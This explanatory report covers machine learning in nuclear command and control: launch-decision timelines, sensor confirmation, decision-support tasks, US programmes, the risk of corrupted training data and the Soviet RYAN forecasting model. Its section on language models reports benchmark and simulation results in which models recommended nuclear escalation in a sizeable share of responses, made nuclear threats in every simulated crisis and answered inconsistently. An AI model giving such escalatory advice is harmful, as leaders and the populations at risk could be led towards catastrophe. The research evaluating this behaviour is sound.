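# Machine learning in nuclear command and control: decision support, dynamic retargeting and the risk of data poisoning

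## How a nuclear decision is made and how a learning system works

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, command posts and links through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. Nuclear-armed states are modernising these systems, and some plan to add machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of instructions written by an engineer. Someone who tampers with the examples can change how the software later behaves, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned system in NC3 could produce wrong estimates of how soon an attack is coming or how strong the evidence for it is.

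The harm such an error could do depends on how leaders use warnings and how long they have to act on them. The US government publishes an outline of its system, including the main sensors and the conversations that would follow an alert, but it keeps the detailed procedures and timings secret. The minute-by-minute figures available to the public therefore come from former officers and outside analysts. Much less is public about other countries' systems.

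### What the American system has to do

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that nuclear command and control comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the armed services and commands. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernising them would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

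One requirement governs all of nuclear command and control, and *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) uses its usual name, "always/never". When the president orders a launch, crews must always be able to carry it out, even if parts of the network have been destroyed. No weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. These two demands conflict. For example, a spare route for launch orders makes a real order more likely to get through, but it also adds a place where a mistaken order could enter.

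The Department of Defense has published two different lists of what NC3 is for. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 Nuclear Matters Handbook, has five functions:

- situation monitoring, which covers friendly and adversary forces, emerging nuclear powers and other events of interest;
- planning, the writing and revising of plans for using nuclear weapons;
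- decision-making, the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons;
- force direction, the carrying out of decisions to execute or terminate a strike or to disable weapons;
- force management, the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of the forces.

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of nuclear policy, also lists five functions but divides them differently. The first is "detection, warning and attack characterization", which is narrower than situation monitoring and closer to the moment of attack. Planning becomes "adaptive nuclear planning", and decision-making becomes "decision-making conferencing". Receiving and executing the president's orders is a separate function, while force direction and force management are combined into one. These differences affect where learning software might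 fit. A program that estimated an adversary's intentions from intelligence reports would fit easily under situation monitoring but less easily under detection. Software that reassigned weapons to new targets would belong under adaptive planning.

### From the first heat signal to the launch order

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer and a founder of the disarmament group Global Zero, reconstructed the American decision sequence for responding to a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) starts when the Russian missiles launch.

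About a minute later, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust from the engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The satellites immediately send their data to warning teams at several sites, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. By minute 4, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and set up a conference call with whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to describe the threat, the response options and their consequences, and to recommend an option.

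Meanwhile, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and computers refine the predicted points of impact. Officials use the term "attack assessment" for the overall judgement of whether an attack is under way, who is responsible, how large it is and what it is aimed at. The Department of Defense divides the work into surveillance, correlation of the sensor data with intelligence, warning, and the assessment itself. Warning includes voice calls to the sensor sites to check that the readings are valid. For a missile or air attack on North America, the assessment step is based on the sensor data and the NORAD commander's judgement of whether to believe them.

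The president then makes the choice. In a separate paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service explains that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. An aide carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president can pick one or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. According to Blair, the advisers on the line only listen unless the president asks for their views, and in exercises and real events some have failed to join in time. The president uses codes from a card known as the "biscuit" as proof of identity. The Pentagon's war room then sends the forces an order about half the length of a tweet.

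That order specifies the plan and the launch time. According to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, an article archived in January 2017, it also carries codes that crews check against codes in their own safes. Crews of silo-based missiles can then launch within about 60 seconds, and submarine crews within 12 minutes.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile launched from Russian territory would have a flight time of around 30 minutes, and that one fired from a submarine near the US coast might take half as long. There is no comparable public sequence for the submarine case, so the right-hand column of the table applies Blair's timings to a 15-minute flight. This calculation does not show what procedure officers would follow.

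| Step | Minutes after an ICBM launch (Blair) | Minutes left if a submarine's missile lands at minute 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | 1 | 14 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 11 |
| Officers notify the president and open the conference | 4 to 9 | 11 to 6 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 6 to 5 |
| Radars detect the missiles and teams confirm the attack | 10 to 15 | 5 to 0 |
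| President deliberates | 10 to 17 | 5 to none |
| President gives the order and authenticates it | 17 to 17.5 | none |
| War room sends the order | 18 to 20 | none |
| Crews authenticate it and prepare the missiles | 20 to 22 | none |
| US ICBMs leave their silos | 22 to 27 | none |
| Russian ICBM warheads begin to detonate | 27 to 30 | not applicable |

Estimates of how much of the half-hour the president would have to decide vary. Blair's sequence allows about seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it below ten. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's explainer for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives two to three minutes at best. Part of the gap probably comes from when each analyst starts counting. In Blair's sequence, the radars may not finish confirming the attack until minute 15, and a president who waited for them would have two minutes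 left, which is close to Lewis's figure. To use the full seven minutes, the president would have to start deciding with only satellite data.

A submarine attack would leave the president less time. In Blair's timings, the first American launch comes five minutes after the president's decision, so to launch a missile before minute 15, the president would have to decide as soon as the briefing ended. The president might have slightly longer in practice, because officers would presumably hurry and a missile fired from off the Atlantic coast would take longer to reach the inland silos than to reach Washington. Blair also thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no warning time.

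### Two kinds of sensor

The United States looks for an attack with two types of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect heat, and radars detect radio waves reflected by solid objects. Sunlight glinting off high cloud might produce an infrared signal like that of a missile's exhaust, but it would produce no radar echo.

Accounts differ on how strict the rule is. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense says only that two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and make the assessment as credible as possible. In Blair's sequence, officers call the president several minutes before radar detects anything. These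 accounts can all be true if the rule applies to the final confirmation and officers can raise the first alarm earlier. That is an inference, since the actual rule is not public. If it is right, a president would start weighing options using a confidence level based on one type of sensor.

### Launch under attack

The time pressure comes mainly from one option, launch under attack, which means firing American ICBMs after an adversary's missiles have taken off and before they arrive. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required, explains why the problem centres on ICBMs. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can move to safety if the warning comes early enough, but a missile in a silo can only leave by being fired. In Blair's sequence, the submarines do not start launching until minute 35,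 after the Russian warheads have begun to land, and the delay does not weaken their share of the retaliation.

Chambers and colleagues, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, consider the danger of a hasty launch small. Successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. If an attack threatened only some of the silos, hundreds of other ICBMs would remain, along with the submarines and bombers. Leaders would face strong pressure to launch only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which Chambers and colleagues judge extremely unlikely. They also object to the usual description of a fixed sequence from warning to launch. They argue that leaders would go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, and that launching would be one possible outcome, not the default. An attack assessment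 would also take the international situation into account, so an unexpected warning in peacetime would meet more doubt than one during a war.

Critics reply that the option's very existence is dangerous. In the Congressional Research Service's summary of the debate, they point to false warnings during the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that the president can already choose to wait, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Both sides accept that the machinery for a launch within minutes is in place, but they disagree about whether a president would use it on a wrong assessment, and there is no record of such a decision to settle the matter. Chambers and colleagues weaken their own reassurance by conceding that a president who feared that the command system itself was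 about to fail, or who did not expect to survive, might feel pressed to act whatever the state of the silos.

Most nuclear decisions would probably allow more time than the half-hour of an ICBM attack. Chambers and colleagues think the most likely occasion for a prompt American strike is a regional war in which an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon, with hours or a few days to respond. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks in some scenarios. With that much time, a president would rely less on radar tracks and more on intelligence about what the adversary means to do next, so software that sorts or interprets intelligence would have more influence than it would during an ICBM attack.

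### How other states differ

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the American sequence is a poor guide to most of them. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia's system resembles the American one in that it is large and decades old, with hundreds of linked parts under a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler and has little Cold War hardware to work around, so China can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan place authority in committees. In India's Nuclear Command Authority, an Executive Council supports a Political Council chaired by the prime minister. In Pakistan, the prime minister leads the National Command Authority, and a military body called the Strategic Plans Division manages nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command centres near the seat of government and have less infrastructure, so the loss of one site could do more damage.

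### Written rules and learned behaviour

Computers have helped with early warning since the 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE linked warning systems to the centres that controlled interceptor aircraft. Most of this automation has followed rules that people wrote. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile warning still relies on rule-based software, which identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators to validate. A rule might raise an alert whenever a heat source exceeds a certain brightness or an object follows a ballistic path. An engineer chose the threshold, and a reviewer can read it, ask why it has that value, and test the program with inputs just above and below it.

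A machine learning system derives its behaviour from examples, called training data. These might be thousands of infrared recordings, each labelled as a missile launch or as something harmless. Engineers also choose a model, a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A very small model might multiply the brightness of a heat source by one weight and its duration by another, add the results, and convert the sum into a number between 0 and 1. At first the weights are arbitrary, so the answers are useless. During training, a computer runs the examples through the model, measures how far each answer is from the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors stop falling.

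After training, the engineers usually freeze the weights and give the model new, unlabelled recordings. A model could also keep adjusting itself in service, but in 2025 Shanahan knew of no evidence that anyone had fielded a true self-learning system. The separation between training and operation matters for security because any fault in the training examples is already fixed in the weights when the model enters service, and the operators may never have seen those examples.

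Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, stacks many layers of such calculations. It handles images, speech and faint signals far better than hand-written rules do. But a large model has millions or billions of weights, and no single weight means anything to a reader. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and they describe rule-based programs as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A trained model with frozen weights can be deterministic too, but it has no rule that a reviewer can read and dispute. Strategic Command nonetheless intends to use artificial intelligence "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to its then commander, quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

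A model of this sort typically outputs a probability, such as 0.92 that a recording shows a launch. This probability may not be well calibrated, meaning that events scored at 0.92 may not turn out to be launches 92 per cent of the time. Someone also has to choose the threshold above which the system issues an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections (launches without an alert) but increases false alarms (alerts without a launch), and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better model or better data.

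Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even an accurate warning system can produce alarms that are almost all false. Suppose, with invented figures, that satellites record a million harmless heat sources a year and a model mistakes one in 100,000 of them for a launch. That error rate is excellent by ordinary standards, but it would still produce ten false alarms a year. A second type of sensor can greatly reduce this number. If radars wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of those alarms, confirmed false alarms would drop to one a century. This calculation holds only if the two sensors err independently. There is a good physical reason to expect that, since satellites detect heat and radars detect radio echoes. But two learned models interpreting these signals might still fail together if both were trained on data with the same flaw.

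## Decision support: what it means and what is being built

Decision support is software that gathers, interprets or presents information and options to people who then decide. Parts of the American warning sequence already work this way, with computers refining the predicted points of impact while officers prepare to brief the president. Machine-learning software could take over more of the judgements that people now make between the sensor reading and the briefing.

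### Six tasks

The term "decision support" covers tasks that differ widely in how much they influence the final choice. The table lists six, from least to most influential, with invented examples.

| Task | Example of an output | What remains for a person to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing sensor data | One track that combines satellite and radar readings of the same object | Work out what the object is |
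| Flagging anomalies | A notice that a sensor's readings, or an adversary's troop movements, are unusual | Find out why |
| Assessing an attack | A 90 per cent probability that ten missiles are heading for American silos | Judge whether to believe it |
| Forecasting | The chance that an adversary will launch within a day | Decide how to treat something that has not happened |
| Generating options | Three workable plans with their expected consequences | Choose one, or ask for others |
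| Ranking options | One plan marked as the best | Accept or reject it |

Outputs further down the table have more influence because they replace more of the user's own reasoning. An officer looking at a fused track can still conclude that the object is a harmless space launch. A president looking at a single top-ranked plan would have to question the assessment, the forecast and the list of alternatives to reach a different view. But a mistake in even the least influential task can spread. If fusion software merges two objects into one, every later output that uses the track will contain the error.

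Some proposals for the less influential tasks could make warning safer. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. It could also check sensor readings for odd patterns that indicate faulty equipment, which has caused several false alarms.

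Nuclear forces can also use AI for work that does not inform decisions about using the weapons, such as maintenance. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, published in August 2026, the Air Force wants one AI interface for its Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 separate systems.

### One option and three minutes

Automated launch would mean that weapons fire without a person choosing to fire them. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow this, although they have made no formal commitment to renounce it, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out. One difference is that with decision support, the weapons stay where they are if nobody acts.

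In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that came close to making a launch decision rather than supporting one. According to published accounts, leaders would activate it during a crisis, and its sensors would then check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the high command. If both conditions held, a small crew in a bunker would gain the authority to launch rockets that broadcast orders to the surviving forces. The crew would still have to act, but sensors and written rules would determine when they had the authority to do so.

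A harder case is one in which the president keeps the authority to launch. Suppose the president has three minutes left to decide and a screen shows one recommended option. This is decision support, because nothing launches without the president's order. But a president who would approve any plan on the screen controls only whether to strike, while the software determines the targets and the scale. If the screen also gives a 95 per cent probability that an attack is under way, the president may have little independent basis for deciding even whether to strike.

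Something similar already happens without AI, since the head of Strategic Command recommends an option in a very short briefing. But a president can ask a general for reasons, and a general passing on a model's ranking might have none to give. The software's influence therefore depends less on the formal boundary than on whether the president sees an alternative, such as waiting for the radars, and has time to consider it.

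### American statements and programmes

General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command until 2025, described its plans in two speeches in late 2024. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), an article on the defence news site TWZ, quotes both. In October, Cotton said that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex and urgent situations, and that AI must never make the decisions. In November, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, he said that a president who asks for a particular kind of action might now wait "a couple of hours" for Strategic Command to work out how to execute it. He wanted to return with options in "a couple of minutes".

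Cotton also mentioned processing surveillance data and tracking the status of American forces. These remarks cover fusing data and generating options, but not ranking the options. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy proposal, adds that Cotton hoped AI would help combine nuclear and conventional operations and speed up data sharing with allies. Cotton also called for research into cascading failures and unexpected behaviour.

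At a symposium in 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. Neuman thought speed was probably the most critical benefit. One proposed use was to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces when some routes might be compromised. TWZ reports that Neuman also warned that AI is only as good as its data, and that if the data were corrupted, there would be no way to know whether an output was right. Neuman's remedy was to keep a human in the loop, but a person can catch corrupted data only by comparing it with another source, such as a separate sensor.

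Training data can be flawed even when no attacker has tampered with it. Speakers at a symposium on strategic stability, described by the University of California research institute IGCC, worried that some training data for decision support is of questionable quality and could lead to escalatory decisions.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has named machine learning and AI as one of three trends changing the strategic environment, along with information warfare and precision strike, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Correll also warned that states are investing in deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns to manipulate how their rivals see events and make decisions. Those remarks do not describe a decision-support programme.

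It is hard to establish how much AI the American system already contains, partly because people use the term loosely. The Federation of American Scientists says that "simpler forms of AI" are already used in areas including early-warning sensors, while Mishra and Reiner describe current missile warning as rule-based. Both can be right if the simpler forms are programs that follow written rules. Such programs have no training data to poison.

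Evidence of learning software under development is firmer. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was working on a machine learning program for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to Agahi, the program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Such a filter could spare operators many false alarms, but it could also discard a real missile that moved in an unfamiliar way. In November 2026, Agahi still wrote of the benefits as depending on the program's success.

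The most detailed public specification is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit that closed on 24 September 2026. The Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The software must attribute events to actors and distinguish objects that are close together. It should also find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts could not detect.

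Results must appear within 5 seconds of the data's arrival, and the goal is 2 seconds. Outputs must come with confidence scores, transparent reasoning and provenance (a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it). The Defense Innovation Unit wants both displays for human operators and direct connections to other machines, so that alerts can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". An automated workflow falls outside the definition of decision support because no person decides before the next machine acts, even if that machine only points another sensor at the object.

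The request concerns space and missile threats and is not labelled nuclear. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places it in missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. Peck also reports that in July 2026 Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI company Camgian to put AI into air and missile defence. A connection to nuclear command is an inference, but a plausible one, because attack assessment depends on the same kinds of satellite and radar data, and the officers responsible for it would obviously want a better picture of incoming missiles.

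The Unit wants to capture decision-support records to train models, and it favours companies that can retrain their models while the system is in service. Both matter for data poisoning because new training data would keep arriving after the first round of tests.

Scharre and Depp (2026) caution in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* against reading too much into such plans. They wrote in June that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The department was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, and it had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Perry World House likewise expects armed forces to take years to absorb AI, because they must fit it into training, doctrine and routine.

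This makes a major overhaul of the warning system unlikely in the near term, but machine learning could still influence nuclear decisions indirectly. The officers who brief a president in a nuclear crisis would draw on ordinary intelligence. If machine learning software had sorted or summarised that intelligence, it would affect the briefing even if no one had approved a nuclear AI programme.

### China, Russia, Britain and France

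Public evidence about the other major nuclear powers consists mostly of declarations. Scharre and Depp note that China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but using machine learning for any of the six tasks in the table would be compatible with that promise. China's simpler command system may make new technology easier to adopt, but China has not publicly confirmed any use of machine learning in nuclear warning or planning.

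Russia has said that Perimeter still exists. Published descriptions of the system involve fixed conditions, so Perimeter is evidence that Moscow has been willing to automate part of its command system, but not that Moscow uses machine learning there.

Britain's 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy promises to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons however the country uses AI in its strategic systems. The wording allows for such use without confirming it. France, Britain and the United States made a similar promise together in 2022. President Macron's plan of March 2026, as Perry World House summarises it, concerns a larger arsenal and the protection of other European states, and includes nothing about software. All four governments would probably classify any such programme, so their silence is only weak evidence that none exists.

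### Language models as advisers

Most of the projects above use software to interpret sensor data. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could in principle also generate and rank options. No nuclear-armed state has announced that such a model will advise its leader on using nuclear weapons, but researchers have begun to study what advice these models would give.

In December 2026, Scale AI and the Futures Lab at CSIS released a test called the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark. According to the project page, CSIS's *Nuclear Decisionmaking Benchmark*, the test explores how advanced models handle some of the most consequential decisions in international security. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes 151 expert-written scenarios about crisis escalation, arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. The researchers put them to eight leading models, not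 named in the announcement, and collected about 380,000 responses, or roughly 315 per scenario from each model. In the escalation scenarios, the possible answers ranged from taking no action to using nuclear weapons.

The models differed most on escalation. In the same scenarios, some recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23 per cent of the time and others only 8 per cent. Models that behaved alike on escalation often differed on arms control or non-proliferation, so testing a model on one subject does not reliably show how it will behave on the others.

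The same model could also give different answers to the same question. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, the models gave five identical answers to only 43 per cent of the questions on average, ranging from 25 per cent for the least consistent model to 72 per cent for the most consistent. These figures make the models seem less consistent than they are, because a single different answer is enough to break a set of five. A model that gave its usual answer about 85 per cent of the time on every question would produce five identical answers for roughly 44 per cent of them. But a president would see only one answer, and would not know whether it was the model's usual one.

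The country being advised had a larger effect on the models' choices than wording designed to push them towards a nuclear strike. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. That wording changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and its effect was statistically significant for only three of the eight models.

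These results do not show which model gives the best advice, because the questions have no agreed correct answers. Scale AI also accepts that the benchmark cannot separate bias from a reasonable response to different circumstances. For example, a human expert might also expect North Korea to turn to nuclear weapons sooner than the United States, because its conventional forces are weaker. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject, since Peck reports that it is working with the defence company BAE on AI for missile defence. Scale AI does say that passing such tests would not show that a model is ready to inform national-security decisions.

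Other studies suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. CSIS's earlier *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* tested eight older models, which recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China. That test covered foreign policy generally, so the pattern may not hold for nuclear use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes 21 simulated crises in which language models played the opposing leaders. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, but full-scale nuclear war was rare. A single multiple-choice question cannot capture that difference between threatening and acting.

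There are few better tests available, and CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* notes that developers designed most benchmarks to measure commercial or academic performance, not nuclear decision support. The evidence so far shows that changing the model, or just asking again, can change the advice, but not how much that advice would sway a leader who also had human advisers and intelligence reports.

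### Would faster processing give leaders more time?

Cotton's hope of replacing hours with minutes reflects the main argument for decision support, which is that faster software would leave leaders more time to think. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Leaders have limited time, and preparing information uses up some of it.
2. Learning software can prepare the information faster.
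3. Leaders are waiting for the steps that the software would speed up.
4. Checking the software's output takes less time than the software saves.
5. Leaders receive the time saved and use it to deliberate.

Few people would dispute the first two. Whether leaders are waiting for these steps depends on the type of crisis. In Blair's timeline of a Russian missile attack, cutting the interval between satellite detection and the warning teams' report to a few seconds would save at most three minutes, which could extend the president's deliberation from seven minutes to ten. Three minutes would matter even more if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

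Software cannot remove the other delays so easily, because advisers still have to join the call and radars cannot detect a missile before it comes into view. Better sensors may matter as much as faster analysis. At a March 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), senators asked Cotton about the radio frequencies that military radars use. Cotton replied that losing early detection would deprive leaders of "decision space".

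The time spent checking a warning is harder to cut. If software saved three minutes by replacing the warning officers' calls to the sensor sites, the president would have longer to consider a less reliable warning. This would help only if the software caught errors at least as well as the officers, or if the calls continued while the president deliberated.

Critics mainly dispute the argument's last premise, because they expect faster operations or higher expectations to absorb the time saved. If one side can plan a strike in minutes, its adversary may feel it must also prepare faster, and both may end up with less time than before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* takes the related view that AI is speeding up decision support in ways that increase competition and the risk of escalation. Expectations can have the same effect inside one government,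 where advisers who know that options take two minutes to produce may press for a decision within the next minute.

More information also takes more time to absorb, so a president who receives twice as much material twice as fast gains no time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could accelerate escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

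The evidence for absorption is indirect. Neuman told the 2025 symposium that the United States would lose if it ignored AI, which suggests that at least some officers see speed as a way to keep up with rivals. According to Agahi, AI greatly shortened the time American forces needed to choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Agahi cites a strike that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab as a warning about acting on poorly verified intelligence. But commanders in a conventional air campaign have reasons to strike quickly and often, while a president facing a nuclear decision may have strong reasons to wait.

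The two sides' arguments are strongest in different kinds of crisis. Once ballistic missiles are in the air, an adversary cannot make them arrive sooner in response to faster American software, so the president could keep most of the time saved, but that would be only a few minutes. In a crisis lasting days, software could save hours of planning, but nothing physical would stop both countries from using those hours to move faster. Records of command exercises could show whether leaders with faster tools take longer to decide, but governments do not publish those records.

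## Predicting an adversary's launch

A reliable forecast made before a launch could give a president days of warning, while faster software can save only a few minutes once missiles are in the air. "Prediction" is used for three tasks that rely on different evidence: detecting a launch that has already happened and calculating where the missile will land, inferring from an adversary's preparations that a launch is near, and estimating whether a government will decide to attack. Only the second and third produce a launch forecast, an estimate made before sensors detect a launch of the chance that an adversary will launch within a stated period.

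### Launches, preparations and decisions

| Task | Main evidence | Warning before launch | Real cases to learn from | Main limits on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Heat from the exhaust, radar echoes | None | Many missile tests and space launches | Natural signals that resemble a launch, faulty equipment |
| Inferring a launch from preparations | Movements of missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads | Days, hours or none | Many exercises and alerts, but no nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state | Exercises resemble preparations, and forces on alert need few preparations |
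| Forecasting a decision to attack | Intelligence about leaders, political and economic data | Possibly days or longer | None that is comparable | Leaders may hide their intentions, change their minds or not yet have decided |

Detection is the easiest of the three because physics restricts what a missile can do. Once the engine stops, gravity largely determines the missile's path, so computers can calculate the point of impact.

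Warning systems still make errors. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five missiles, knew that the system was new and relatively untested, and decided not to report an attack. The system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles. Dual phenomenology guards against such errors, but Petrov caught this one by considering what a real attack would look like.

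Preparations are harder to interpret. Before a launch, an adversary might move mobile missiles out of their bases, send submarines to sea or load bombers. Satellites and intercepted messages can reveal some of this, but armed forces do the same things in exercises and when they fear an attack themselves. An adversary can also skip many of these steps. In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, Markus Wolf (1984), who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded a Soviet general's explanation that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily produce every warning sign. How accurately a launch can be predicted therefore depends on the adversary. A country that stores its warheads away from its missiles has to do more before a launch than one whose crews can fire within a minute of receiving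 an order.

No sensor can measure a political intention. The Soviet general wanted foreign intelligence officers to discover a Western decision to attack as early as possible, while military intelligence watched the readiness of Western forces. The general preferred evidence from the adversary's own documents, and officers were to use the list of warning signs when they could not get those documents. Even complete access to a government's papers would not be enough to predict an attack if its leaders had not yet decided, and they could still change their minds after deciding.

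### The Soviet RYAN programme

The Soviet Union tried to do both kinds of forecasting in a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of what is public about it comes from two sources. Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* introduces 233 pages of translated files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which worked on the programme with the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence agency. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) is a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The National Security Archive (2015) published it after trying for 12 years to obtain its release, and parts of it are still blacked out.

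According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), the KGB developed a computer model in the mid-1970s and put it into operation in 1979. The model measured what Soviet officials called the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of military, economic and political power. KGB analysts reasoned that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive superiority, so tracking the balance could warn of the danger. The model therefore estimated Soviet weakness, which would indicate a coming attack only if the analysts were right that weakness would invite one.

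The database reportedly held 40,000 weighted elements, based on the factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program combined these data into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The specialists believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, but preferred 70 as a margin. They would consider the country dangerously inferior below 40. The KGB at first hoped that technological progress would raise the score, but the score had fallen to 45 by 1984.

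The Politburo, the small group that led the Soviet Union, reportedly received the results once a month, but PFIAB could not establish how much they influenced the leaders' thinking. It found no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans based on the score, and the model was apparently not tied to any military plan. A partly blacked-out sentence in the review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but it is unclear whose view this was because of the missing words. PFIAB suspected that the model appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and might have trusted a system that put numbers on a confusing situation.

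The thresholds of 40, 60 and 70 were matters of judgement, because the United States had never attacked the Soviet Union and nobody could check them against events. A poor year for the Soviet economy could presumably lower the score even if American intentions stayed the same. Using the Second World War as a guide probably added to the fear of surprise. A historical study by the CIA (1997) concluded that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 had influenced both RYAN and Moscow's wider view of the threat.

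In 1981, RYAN also became a worldwide search for warning signs. That May, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He ordered a special institute within the agency to design the search by November, and some officers later thought the rush had produced poor instructions. The KGB and its allies were to look for plans for nuclear strikes, mobilisation and the deployment of forces. They were also to watch the president's airborne headquarters, the flow of money and gold on Wall Street, and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. A KGB catalogue from November 1984, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive has published in translation, lists 292 indicators.

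In February 1983, Moscow told KGB stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. It estimated that a NATO strike would come 7 to 10 days after a preliminary decision to attack. In the London station, none of the political officers who concentrated on RYAN believed that an attack was near. Two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. Yet the station kept sending alarming reports about Western military preparations because Moscow demanded them, and these officers thought that the station might be partly to blame for Moscow's fears.

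The London reports contaminated the programme although no enemy had tampered with it. If officers wrote their warnings mainly because headquarters had asked for them, ten such reports would contain little more information than the original request. An analyst in Moscow who received similar warnings from several capitals might still have counted them as independent evidence. The damage to the reporting on which Soviet analysts relied is documented, but PFIAB did not know the model's individual data elements, so it is unclear whether any of these reports changed the score.

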